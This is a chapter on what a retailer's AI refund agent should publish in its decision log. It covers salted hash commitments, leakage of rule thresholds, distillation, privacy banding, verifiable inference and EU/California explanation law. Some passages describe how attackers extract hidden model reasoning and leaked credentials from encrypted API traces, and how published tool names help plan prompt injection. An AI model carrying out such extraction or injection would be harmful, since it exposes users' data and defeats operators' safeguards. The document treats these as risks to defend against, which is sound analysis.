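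### Publishing at two speeds

The costs of speed come from publishing the contents of entries, while tampering becomes possible when the operator is slow to commit itself to those contents. An operator can therefore publish a hash of each entry at once and the contents later. For the $90 refusal it would work like this:

1. At 14:05:09 the gateway writes entry 2,817 and generates a salt, a long random number used for this entry only.
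2. It computes a hash of the salt and the entry together.
3. Within a minute the retailer publishes the hash, or sends a witness a checkpoint that covers it. The entry and the salt stay private.
4. A week later, on a date fixed in advance, the retailer publishes the entry and the salt.
5. Anyone can recompute the hash from the two and compare it with the one from 12 March.

If someone has changed "rules 42" to "rules 41" in the meantime, the hashes will differ. The retailer can't choose a new salt that would give the altered entry the original hash, because nobody knows a practical way to find one for SHA-256.

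#### Why the hash needs a salt

A hash can't be reversed, but an outsider can guess the contents and check each guess by hashing it. Suppose the retailer published an unsalted hash of the refund amount. Claims run up to $500, so there are only 50,000 possible amounts, counted to the cent. A laptop can hash all of them in well under a second, and the amount whose hash matches is the customer's claim.

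Hashing several fields together helps less than one might expect. A short public entry might contain the time, the amount, one of three outcomes and one of ten reason codes. For an outsider who knows the hour of the claim, the number of possible entries is:

3,600 seconds × 50,000 amounts × 3 outcomes × 10 codes = 5.4 billion

A single modern graphics card can test that many in seconds.

With a salt of 128 random bits, the outsider must guess the salt as well as the entry. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible salts, so trying them all for a single amount would take about 10 billion billion years at a trillion guesses a second.

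Each entry needs its own salt. If the retailer used one salt for the whole day, the first entry it opened would reveal the salt, and outsiders could then guess the contents of all the others. If the retailer hashed the amounts alone, two refunds for the same $49.99 kettle would also have the same hash, so readers could see that the amounts matched without knowing what they were.

The salt matters even if the retailer publishes only the root of a Merkle tree. The proof that the lamp customer receives for entry 2,817 includes the hash of entry 2,818, which concerns somebody else. Without a salt, she could use that hash to work out that person's claim.

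#### What two-speed publication leaves open

The retailer could still refuse to open an embarrassing entry or claim to have lost the salt, but readers can detect this by counting. If it published 4,800 hashes for 12 March and opened 4,790, ten entries are missing. Its rules should state in advance that an unopened hash counts as a missing entry. A fixed release date also makes withholding harder, since an operator that could choose the date could delay releasing entries from bad weeks.

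An operator could also publish two hashes for the same claim, one of an approval and one of a refusal, and later open whichever looks better. To prevent this, the retailer has to open every hash, and an inspector has to check that each correlation identifier has only one original decision.

The hashes also reveal how many decisions the agent makes and when. That may not matter for refunds, but a burst of hashes from a trading agent could show rivals that it is active. The retailer can hide the timing within each minute by publishing one checkpoint a minute instead of separate hashes, though the checkpoint still shows the number of entries. To hide the number as well, the retailer would have to add dummy entries and identify them when it opens the batch.

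How long to withhold the contents depends on what makes them sensitive. A trading agent's plan is much less useful to rivals once the position has closed, which took less than 16 hours in Nof1's example. The retailer might wait a week, by which time most payments have gone through or failed and its staff have had several chances to notice a fraud. Its own staff shouldn't have to wait while the public has only hashes. They could receive full entries every 15 minutes and check them every hour, which would reduce the mean number of wrong refusals before discovery to 12.5.

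## What a published log gives away

Delaying publication only postpones exposure, because anyone can copy the log entries once the retailer releases them. That includes claimants who want to get around its rules, AI developers who want training material, attackers, competitors, and people curious about a particular customer. These groups use different fields of the log, and the evidence of harm is much stronger for some groups than for others.

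### Working out the $150 limit

Suppose the public log shows only the amount and outcome of each claim. A reader who sorts the entries by amount can see that the agent approved every small claim and referred every large one to a person. The agent's limit must therefore lie between the largest claim it approved and the smallest one it referred.

If n claims fall at random between $0 and $500, the nearest claim below the limit is about 500/n dollars away on average, and so is the nearest one above it:

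expected width of the bracket ≈ 2 × 500/n dollars

| Period the log covers | Claims | Width of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50 | $20 |
| 1 hour | 200 | $5 |
| 1 day | 4,800 | 21 cents |
| 1 week | 33,600 | 3 cents |

An hour is more than enough in practice, because companies tend to choose round limits and $150 would probably be the only round number in a $5 bracket. So the retailer can't hide the limit just by leaving it out of the log.

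Readers could work out the refund period the same way. If the log also showed the days since delivery, they could see on the afternoon of 12 March that claims made 15 to 30 days after delivery had begun to fail. Here the inference would help customers, because it would expose the faulty update.

### When knowing the rule does harm

A customer who wants $400 for goods that arrived intact would normally have to get past an employee. If she knows the limit, she can file three claims of about $133 and no employee will see any of them. Someone with a valid $60 claim for a scratched table might ask for $149. (Enough of this would produce a pile of claims just under $150, which the retailer could spot in its own log.)

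Knowing the rules can also save customers and staff time. A customer whose $300 chair broke 45 days after delivery might not bother to file a claim after seeing that staff always refuse such claims.

Researchers study this problem as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury chooses a rule. The Contestant, who knows the rule, may spend money or effort to change her features before the Jury applies it. The Jury wants decisions that are right for her original features, so it needs a rule that still works after she has reacted to it.

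Suppose the agent paid refunds only to customers with at least five earlier orders. A fraudster with no orders could place five cheap ones, losing $8 on each, to get a false $90 refund. If the retailer required twelve orders, the fraudster would lose $96, more than the refund. But honest customers with five to eleven orders would have to wait for an employee.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute nearly optimal rules for a natural class of cost functions, but the general problem is much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a widely held assumption in computer science, no method can find even a locally best rule in a reasonable time for every case. A retailer with two or three simple rules can test the alternatives, but a company that publishes a complicated scoring formula shouldn't expect to make it proof against gaming.

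#### Does hiding the rule help?

People who don't know a rule may try to work it out and game it anyway. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, measure the effect of secrecy as the "price of opacity":

price of opacity = error rate with the rule hidden − error rate with the rule published

Both error rates are for rules designed to withstand gaming. Ghalme and colleagues give a condition under which the operator makes fewer mistakes if it publishes its rule. One reason is that a rule designed for people who react to it correctly can fail when they guess wrong about it. Publishing can also lead to more mistakes, according to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field. The survey also describes a compromise in which the operator gradually releases enough information about its rule for qualified people to pass, but too little for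 unqualified people to cheat.

If a retailer publishes a log of claim amounts and outcomes without the rules, a fraudster will sort the 200 entries to find the limit, which an ordinary customer won't bother to do. If the limit is going to leak anyway, the retailer might as well tell everyone that claims above $150 go to a person and take longer.

It can then protect itself with checks that nobody can predict. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the risk of an audit as the lever that research on the subject has neglected. At the retailer, an employee could check a random tenth of the claims below the limit. That is six claims an hour, which would take 12 minutes at two minutes each. If a fraudster split a claim into three, there would be a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of the employee checking at least one part, and the fraudster might lose her account as well as the money.

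These results are theoretical and assume that people know what gaming would require of them and act on that knowledge. They show that gaming can be worthwhile, but not how many of the retailer's customers would try it.

### The case against secrecy

Governments and companies often say that they must keep automated decisions secret to prevent gaming. NYU Law's *Inner Workings* lists tax audits, counter-terrorism, credit scoring and life insurance among the examples. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that such claims are overblown and that people can game a decision in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. They ask three questions:

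- How closely do the features the system uses match what it ideally ought to measure?
- How easily can people change those features?
- Do the changes lead to wrong decisions?

The delivery date does well on all three questions. The refund terms refer to it directly, and the customer can't change it because the courier records it, so publishing the 30-day rule doesn't help a fraudster. The amount does worse, because anyone with several items can split a claim. But a customer who files three claims for three lamps that really did break gets only the money she is owed, so the third question matters even when the answer to the second is worrying.

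Some rules should be public whatever the risk. The 30-day period is a promise to customers, and keeping the agent's version of it secret would only have helped to hide the faulty update. The retailer has a better case for keeping the $150 limit secret. Like a tax authority's rule for choosing whom to audit, the limit determines how closely the retailer checks a claim, not whether the customer deserves the money.

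The price of opacity also supports Cofone and Strandburg's argument, because it means that secrecy can increase errors. Their argument is harder to apply today, however, because an image generator can produce a convincing photograph of a broken lamp in seconds. In 2019, such a photograph usually required a broken lamp. The retailer should therefore ask the second question again from time to time.

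### Copying the model

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. They object when outsiders distill their models, partly because the student may acquire the teacher's skills without its safeguards.

A decision log can be almost a ready-made training set, because its entries may pair an input with the model's reasoning, the tools it called and the result. Publishing the log would help another AI developer or a competing retailer, and most of the harm would fall on the company that supplied the model.

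Developers report demand for such material. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. In November 2026 OpenAI said it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) says that foreign buyers have been buying records of other people's conversations with these models, and a public log would give them similar material for free.

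These accusations come from interested parties. Anthropic uses the same post to argue for export controls on chips. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Researchers found that Kimi K3's reasoning resembled that of Claude Opus 4.8, but The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* quotes them as cautioning that this "cannot causally establish distillation". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defends distillation as an important part of open-source development.

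#### How much the reasoning text adds

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study that trained copies of one student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive security. One version of the training data contained what users normally see (answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions), and the other included the teacher's exact reasoning. After the initial training, students with the exact reasoning usually did better, as OKDIARIO reports. After further training, they stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing power tested; with less, the other students did better. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the spread of cyberattack skills.

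Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, ran an independent test with DeepSeek-R1, a teacher whose reasoning anyone can read. They trained a small model on different parts of R1's output and then gave it exam questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics:

| What the student learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no extra training) | 28.3% |
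| R1's answers | 21.6% |
| R1's answers and summaries of its reasoning | 24.0% |
| R1's answers and a reconstruction of its reasoning | 36.3% |
| R1's answers and its actual reasoning | 43.7% |

Training on answers and summaries alone made the student model worse. But Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model to write plausible reasoning from the answers and summaries, and the student learned a good deal from that. An operator that withholds the reasoning therefore makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. The results varied with the task, and a second student model got worse at programming even when it was trained on R1's actual reasoning.

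The same method worked on a commercial model, GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues paid $173 to collect 10,000 answers with their summaries, so a public log would save someone copying the model very little money. It would, however, spare them the risk that the supplier notices and closes their account.

The retailer's log would reach 10,000 entries in just over two days, all of them about refunds. They would be of little use to someone building a model for mathematics or programming, but a competing retailer could use them to train a cheap refund agent.

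#### Why suppliers show only summaries

Suppliers withhold their models' full reasoning partly to prevent such copying. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues explain in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) that customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google receive at most a summary, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning that their software sends back with the next request. In OpenAI's own tests, automated attacks recovered the reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

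The retailer usually has the full text only if it uses an open-weight model. Its rivals can download the same model, so they have little need to copy it from a log. The risk is greatest for a company that has paid to train its own agent.

Some researchers try to keep reasoning readable for people while making it less useful for training other models. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) removed remarks such as "hmm" and "wait" and put each conclusion before the steps that led to it. A large student model trained on the rewritten text scored 46.88 on a mathematics test, compared with 54.17 for one trained on the original. In 124 comparisons by 31 people, most judged the rewritten text about as informative as the original and clearly preferred it to summaries. The protection is modest, and Zhang and colleagues point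 out that a copier can ignore the published reasoning and reconstruct it from the answers.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) goes further and tampers with the sentences that most affect the model's answer, which are also the ones an inspector most needs. Such methods may suit a chatbot, but a decision log should not contain deliberately altered reasoning presented as the model's own.

### Instructions and tool names

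A published log may include the standing instructions and tool definitions that an operator gives its model before any customer writes to it. An attacker could use both to plan a prompt injection, in which text in something the agent reads, such as a claim form, passes for an instruction. If she knows that the agent can reissue gift cards, she can try to make it do that. She may also learn from the agent's published reasoning why other people's attempts failed.

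This information can appear in tool names, arguments and error messages, and in the full reasoning, where a model may repeat its instructions. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on reasoning that contained system instructions and safety policies. The risk is plausible, but none of the research described here measures how much a tool name helps an attacker.

It also depends on the agent's other defences. The retailer's gateway should enforce the $150 limit in code, whatever text the model receives. If only a sentence in the instructions stops the agent from paying out $5,000, that weakness is a more serious problem than publishing the log. The retailer also has little reason to publish the tool definitions, since the hash in each entry already shows when they changed.

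### Business information

Anyone can add up the amounts in a public log. On a normal day the retailer's agent approves 1,440 claims averaging $75, which comes to $108,000, or about $3.2 million in a 30-day month. If the log includes product names, a competitor can also see which kettle keeps breaking. If it shows when staff settle the larger claims, customers and competitors can see how far behind the help desk is.

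For a retailer, much of this would be more embarrassing than harmful, and customers would benefit from knowing about the kettle. A company running a trading agent has more to lose, judging by the bond market and Alpha Arena, but nobody has measured what a company loses by publishing an agent's log.

### Personal data and passwords

The retailer can remove every name and still expose its customers. If the day's 4,800 claims are spread evenly over the 50,000 possible amounts, the chance that no other customer claims the same amount as the lamp customer is:

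(1 − 1/50,000)⁴⁷⁹⁹ ≈ 91%

If a customer files a claim for a lamp, a neighbour who knows its price and the day of the claim could probably find her entry, even in a log without times. Real prices cluster at amounts such as $49.99, so some customers would be harder to identify. Publishing her claim form and photograph would expose more, such as the inside of her home. The form and photograph may also identify other people, such as a neighbour who signed for the parcel, and a help-desk note may name an employee.

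Panfilov and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of actual leaks. They collected 315,320 blocks of encrypted reasoning from agent session records that many developers had put online, and found a way to make the suppliers' own models write out the contents. They recovered 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to log in. Of these, 62 keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal emails came from genuine user sessions.

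That is about one item for every 570 blocks. The rate for refunds could be much higher, because every claim involves a customer's details. Some developers had tried to clean their records but couldn't read the encrypted part. Some of the personal data came from the model's memory, not from anything the user typed in that session. The suppliers have since blocked this method. Even so, an operator should never publish a field it can't read, because it can't know what the field contains or how long the encryption will hold.

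### Which fields carry the risk

The ratings below are judgements about the refund log, based on the evidence above. The inputs and the full reasoning are risky in nearly every way, and the exact amount is risky in three ways. Someone would need both amounts and outcomes to work out the limit, but a decision log without outcomes would be pointless, so the retailer should focus on protecting the amounts. The policy version and reason code, which helped most in explaining the wrong refusals, reveal comparatively little.

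| Field | Gaming the rules | Copying the model | Helping attackers | Business information | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact time | Low | Low | Low | Some | High |
| Exact amount | High | Low | Low | High | High |
| Outcome | High, with amounts | Some | Low | Some | Low |
| Reason code | Some | Low | Low | Some | Low |
| Policy version number | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Tool names and arguments | Low | Some | Some | Some | Some |
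| Inputs, including photographs and notes | Some | High | Some | High | High |
| Full reasoning | High | High | High | Some | High |
| Encrypted reasoning | Low | Some | High, if it holds passwords | Low | High |

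## Deciding what customers, auditors and the public may see

A field that is risky in public may still be essential to some readers. The exact amount of a claim is one of the most revealing fields in the refund log, but without it an auditor can't check the $150 limit and a customer can't check what the retailer owes her. The retailer therefore needs several versions of each entry. It can design them in four steps:

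1. List the readers.
2. Write down the question that each of them must be able to answer.
3. Choose the fewest fields that answer it.
4. Test what those fields reveal when combined with each other and with what an outsider may already know.

For the refund log, the first three steps might give this:

| Reader | Question | Fewest fields |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Is the agent refusing claims it should approve, and since when? | Time, amount, outcome, reason code, policy version |
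| Customer | Why did the agent refuse my claim, and who can change that? | The rule, her own dates and amount, the way to appeal |
| Auditor | Did every decision in March follow the terms on the website? | Every field, the text of each policy version, the independent records |
| Public | Does the retailer keep its promise to refund valid claims? | Day, rough amount, outcome, reason code, policy version |

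The public may also ask whether the agent treats some groups of customers worse than others. To answer that from the log, readers would need each customer's age or ethnic origin, which the retailer should not publish and may not know. It would be safer for the auditor to make the comparison and publish the result.

### The refund log in four versions

Applied to every field, the same choices produce the following table. The public version comes out a week after the decision.

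| Field | Staff | Customer, own entry only | Auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Exact | Exact | Exact | Day |
| Amount | Exact | Exact | Exact | $100 band |
| Decision and outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reason code | Yes | In words, with the facts behind it | Yes | Yes |
| Policy version | Yes | The rule that applied, in words | Yes, with full text | Yes, with the text of the public rules |
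| Inputs | Only staff handling the claim | What she sent, and the delivery date | Yes | No |
| Stated reasoning | Developers only | No | Yes | No |
| Agent, model and tool versions | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Authorisation | Yes | Who can change the decision | Yes | No |
| Human involvement | Name | Whether a person took part | Role | Whether a person took part |
| Correlation identifier | Yes | As her reference number | Yes | No |
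| Written by | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The public version leaves out the correlation identifier because the customer's emails contain it. Anyone who saw one of those emails could otherwise find her entry in the public log.

For the lamp, the four readers would see:

| Reader | Entry 2,817 |
|---|---|
| Staff | 12 March, 14:05:09. Refused $90.00. Outside refund period. Rules 42. Delivered 20 February. No person involved. C-90417. |
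| Customer | "Our automated system refused your $90.00 claim because you made it 20 days after delivery and it allows 14. It would have approved a claim made within 14 days. If you think this is wrong, reply with the number C-90417 and an employee will review it." |
| Auditor | The complete entry, the texts of rules 41 and 42, the help-desk ticket and the payment processor's record |
| Public | 12 March. $0–100. Refused. Outside refund period. Rules 42. No person involved. |

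The public version is short, but it would have exposed the fault. The agent refused 200 claims on 12 March under rules 42 and none under rules 41. Anyone who read rules 42 would have found a limit of 14 days instead of the 30 promised on the website.

### What the fields reveal together

Removing names and identifiers is the simplest protection, and it fails when an outsider can recognise a person from the fields that remain. To test for this, the retailer can sort a day's entries into groups that look the same to a neighbour who knows roughly when the customer claimed and for what:

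| What the neighbour knows and the log shows | Possible groups | Average claims in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Day and $100 band | 5 | 960 |
| Hour and band | 120 | 40 |
| Day, band and one of 100 product types | 500 | About 10 |
| Hour, band and product type | 12,000 | 0.4 |

Publishing both the hour and the product type of each claim would single out many customers, even though each detail seems harmless alone. The average size of the groups that share an hour and product type would understate this risk, because a few popular products would fill some groups and leave others with a single claim. The retailer should merge any group with fewer than, say, 20 claims.

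A large group doesn't protect privacy if everyone in it had the same result. All 960 claims between $200 and $300 went to a person, so a neighbour who knows someone claimed $250 can work out what happened to that claim. This matters little for refunds but would matter a great deal if the shared result were "suspected fraud".

#### Why bands don't hide the limit

Rounding amounts into bands protects customers better than it protects the rule. The $100–200 band contains 960 claims on a normal day, and the agent approves 480 of them. An observer who guesses that one limit separates approvals from referrals, and that claims are spread evenly within the band, can calculate:

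estimated limit = $100 + $100 × 480/960 = $150

standard error = $100 × √(0.5 × 0.5/960) ≈ $1.60

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. With a month of entries, it falls to about 30 cents.

Real claims may be less evenly spread. If 60% of the claims in the band were for less than $150, the observer would estimate a limit of $160, and more data would not correct the error. The retailer shouldn't count on this error, because anyone can look up its prices and guess the spread better.

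Wider bands hide the limit little better. Suppose the retailer published only the day's totals, 4,800 claims and 1,440 approvals. An observer who knew that claims were spread evenly up to $500 would multiply $500 by the 30% approval rate and get $150 again, with a standard error of $3.30. Observers will be able to estimate the limit from almost any version that shows how often the agent approves claims. The retailer should therefore use bands to protect its customers and rely on unpredictable checks against fraud.

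Totals can also expose a single person if a reader can subtract one total from another. Claims on a normal day add up to about $1.2 million. If the retailer deleted the lamp customer's claim and then republished the total for 12 March, the new total would be exactly $90 lower. The retailer should leave published totals as they are, or round them.

### Free text and reason codes

Customers can write anything in the comment box on a claim form. Many tools, including halo-record, clean this text by looking for patterns, such as 16 digits in a row for a card number.

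A filter for phone numbers won't catch "I'm in hospital until Friday, leave it with Mrs Khan next door". Filters can also delete information an inspector needs, such as a 16-digit courier number that looks like a card number. Suppose one claim in ten has a personal detail in its comment box, and the filter catches 99% of these details. At 4,800 claims a day, the retailer would still publish personal details from about five claims daily. The retailer should keep free text out of the public version and use the filter only as a second protection for the internal one.

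A reason code avoids the problem because the retailer writes the list of codes in advance. However, a code can be too vague for a customer to dispute, so her version also needs the facts. If she reads only "outside refund period", she may assume that she miscounted the days, whereas "20 days after delivery, and our system allows 14" gives her figures to compare with the website. A code can also do harm by itself, as with "photograph appears altered", which amounts to an accusation of fraud. The public version should place that code in a broader category such as "evidence not accepted".

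### Checking an entry that has fields missing

A reader of a shortened entry should still be able to check that it matches the sealed one. If the log software hashes the whole entry at once, the reader would need every field to recompute the hash, so she can't check the shortened version.

The software can instead hash each field with its own salt, to prevent readers from guessing hidden values, and then hash those results together. The retailer gives each reader the fields she may see, with their salts, and only the hashes of the others. She hashes her fields with their salts, hashes the results together with the hashes she received, and checks the final hash against the sealed value. Each hidden field adds 32 bytes to what she receives.

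The software has to record the day and the $100 band as separate fields when it records the exact time and amount. Otherwise the retailer could move a $90 refusal into the $400–500 band without anyone outside noticing. Only the auditor can confirm that each band matches its amount, because only she sees both.

### Rules that the retailer keeps private

Some of the retailer's rules, such as its checks for false photographs, would lose much of their value if everyone could read them. If the retailer keeps them secret, it has to convince outsiders that it follows rules they can't see.

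#### An auditor with full access

The simplest solution is to show everything to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. She can read the private rules, redo decisions and tell the public whether they were correct.

The public has to trust the auditor, which is harder if the retailer chose her, pays her and decides what she may report. The retailer can reduce this problem by publishing her instructions before she starts and agreeing that she will publish her conclusions whatever they are. Giving her a copy of the log creates another copy that someone could steal, so it would be better for her to work on the retailer's systems, as long as she can take checkpoints away with her.

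#### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Cryptography offers a way to replace some of this trust. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed that an organisation commit itself to a secret rule in advance and later prove that it applied the rule to each case. The proof is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. For the refund limit it would work like this:

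1. The retailer publishes a salted hash of the limit before the agent uses it.
2. For each claim, it publishes a salted hash of the amount, together with the outcome.
3. It computes a proof that the hidden amount, compared with the hidden limit, leads to that outcome.
4. Anyone can check the proof without learning the amount or the limit.

The retailer could no longer apply a lower limit to customers it disliked. But such a proof doesn't show that the rule is right or that the inputs are true. If the retailer had committed to rules 42, all 480 wrong refusals would have come with valid proofs. Anyone who had the bands could also still work out the limit from the outcomes.

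Comparing two numbers is a tiny computation, and larger computations take more work to prove. Running a large language model is a very large one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews systems that prove a given model produced a given output. For a model with 13 billion parameters, one system took 803 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens. The refund agent decides a claim every 18 seconds, so the retailer would need about 45 such processors even if each decision took only one pass.

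A model writes an answer in many passes, and *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer pass by pass would take about 18 days. The newest methods prove a whole answer at once and take less time. Xia and colleagues report that one of them handles 86 to 174 tokens a minute, though only for models of 124 to 270 million parameters, which are very small by current standards.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes its method as able to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, while keeping the proof the same size. A short proof is quick to check but may still take very long to produce. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's claim of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one processor. At that speed, a 500-token decision would take under ten seconds, which would make such proofs practical for refunds. The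 vendor's claim comes from a blog post that was not peer reviewed, so a buyer should ask for an independent test.

The retailer probably can't buy such proofs yet. If it uses a supplier's closed model, only the supplier has the parameters needed to produce them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and rated the technique "Requires R&D". The retailer could still move its fixed rules out of the model into ordinary code and produce proofs for that code.

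#### Wikipedia's edit filters

Wikipedia keeps rules private without cryptography. Its edit filters compare each edit with patterns such as swear words or text entirely in capitals. *Protection from Evil and Good* (2023) explains that a filter warns the user, flags the edit or refuses it, depending on its settings. English Wikipedia has an extensive set of these filters, which catch many bad edits before anyone can read them, according to *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022).

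Wikipedia publicly logs what its edit filters do but keeps some of their rules private so that vandals can't easily evade them. Trusted volunteers can read the private rules, and users can report what they think are filter errors.

The retailer could divide its rules in the same way, publishing the refund period and keeping the fraud checks private. The public log would show only that a check led to a refusal or a referral. A few employees and the auditor would read the checks themselves.

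This arrangement is inexpensive and easy to explain, but secrecy protects it only to a limited extent. A vandal can keep changing an edit until it gets through, and a fraudster can do the same with a claim. When a private rule is faulty, the public can see odd results, but only a few people can find the cause. Wikipedia has many volunteers who may notice and complain, while the retailer has far fewer people looking and so depends more on its auditor.

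### What the law guarantees the person affected

The customer's version must contain at least what the law entitles her to see. In the EU, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain decisions that affect them. It covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

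The Court of Justice of the EU settled what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her little about the assessment, citing trade secrets. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she did receive contradicted the assessment by indicating that her credit was very good.

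The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

The sentence "It would have approved a claim made within 14 days" does this for the lamp customer better than the whole of entry 2,817, with its hashes and version numbers, which would not. The word "actually" is harder to satisfy when a model makes the judgment itself, because its stated reasoning may omit what influenced it. The retailer can be more confident in this explanation because the gateway repeated the date check in ordinary code.

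#### Trade secrets

The Court also ruled that an operator can't decide by itself to withhold an explanation because it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. The Court found that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

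The lamp customer might want the text of the fraud checks, or other customers' entries to compare with her own. The retailer could object to giving them to her directly, but it would have to show them to the authority, whose staff have a duty of professional secrecy. It should therefore keep its private rules in a form it can hand over, with a record of which version applied on which day.

It is unclear whether refusing a $90 refund is significant enough for Article 15(1)(h). The Austrian contract involved only €10 a month, so a small sum doesn't seem to rule the right out, but nobody asked the Court where the threshold lies. In any case, a customer can request a copy of the personal data the retailer holds about her. That would probably include the employee's note "third claim this year", so staff should write such notes assuming the customer may read them.

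#### California

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it. These rules apply only to "significant decisions", which provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Retail refunds are not on the list, so the rules most likely do not cover the refund agent.

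| | EU, Article 15(1)(h) | California |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Significant decisions on the list, without real human involvement |
| What the person can learn | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The purpose, the logic, the result and any person's role in it |
| Trade secrets | An authority or court weighs them in each case | The business may leave them out |

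The California rules recognise human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who rejects applicants after reading only an agent's summary may fail this test, and the decision would then count as automated.

People can normally opt out of automated decisions, but a business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. The business must tell people in advance that it uses automated decision-making and how to ask for an explanation. The explanation may omit trade secrets and anything that would weaken the business's defences against fraud.

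Consumer Reports (2025), an American consumer organisation, asked the agency to remove the protection for trade secrets and to restore a reminder of the right to an explanation after an unfavourable decision. The final rules kept the protection, and their section on access does not include the reminder. An applicant may therefore have to remember a notice she read weeks before the decision. An operator can easily avoid this by putting the explanation in the refusal.

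If a business made more than four automated decisions about a person in twelve months, it may answer that person's request with a summary of all of them, so people who use a service often may get less detail. A decision log makes the summary unnecessary because the operator can look up each entry in seconds.

### Erasing a customer from a log that nobody may alter

In some circumstances, the GDPR also gives people a right to have an operator erase their data. The operator can do this without breaking the hash chain by wiping the separately stored contents and recording the deletion, as in *aiAuthZ*.

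For this to work, the operator must also delete the salt, so that nobody can later guess the contents, and backups and the auditor's copies must follow the same deletion schedule. The operator can't recall anything it has published, which is the strongest reason to keep personal data out of the public version from the start. Witnesses don't create this problem if they hold only counts and hashes.

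If each field has its own salt, the retailer can erase part of an entry. In the lamp entry, it might delete the photograph, the exact time, the amount and the reference number, and keep the day, the band, the reason code and "rules 42". An auditor could still count the refusals under rules 42, but she could no longer redo this decision. The remaining fields and hashes still count as personal data if anyone could link them to the customer, so the retailer should repeat the group test on them.

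Erasing a customer's data can conflict with her interests. If the retailer deletes her entry in April and discovers the fault in May, it can no longer tell that it owes her $90. The GDPR allows an operator to keep data it needs for legal claims, and the retailer should explain this to a customer whose dispute is still open.

An operator could also use erasure as an excuse to delete embarrassing entries. Each deletion entry should therefore include the reason, such as a customer's request or the end of the retention period, and the auditor should compare the deletions with the requests received. If the operator deleted the entries for 150 of the 200 wrong refusals from 12 March in one week but had only two requests on file, the auditor would know to investigate those deletions.

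### Whether explanations help customers

The legal rules assume that people who receive an explanation can use it to challenge a decision. Experiments only partly support this. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people worked with software that uses Bayesian optimisation, a method of choosing which settings to try next. Their trust in the software rose significantly when it provided explanations as rules, pictures or ordinary language. Rules produced significant gains on five of six measures of trust, compared with three for pictures and one for language.

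More trust is only useful if the system deserves it. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) tested whether explanations helped people follow an AI system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. The people averaged 63% accuracy and the AI system 75%. Explanations of individual predictions did not significantly improve people's accuracy when working with the system, or their judgement of when to trust it. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which explanations did improve results, but apparently because people accepted more of the AI's advice, right or wrong, and the AI was much better than they were.

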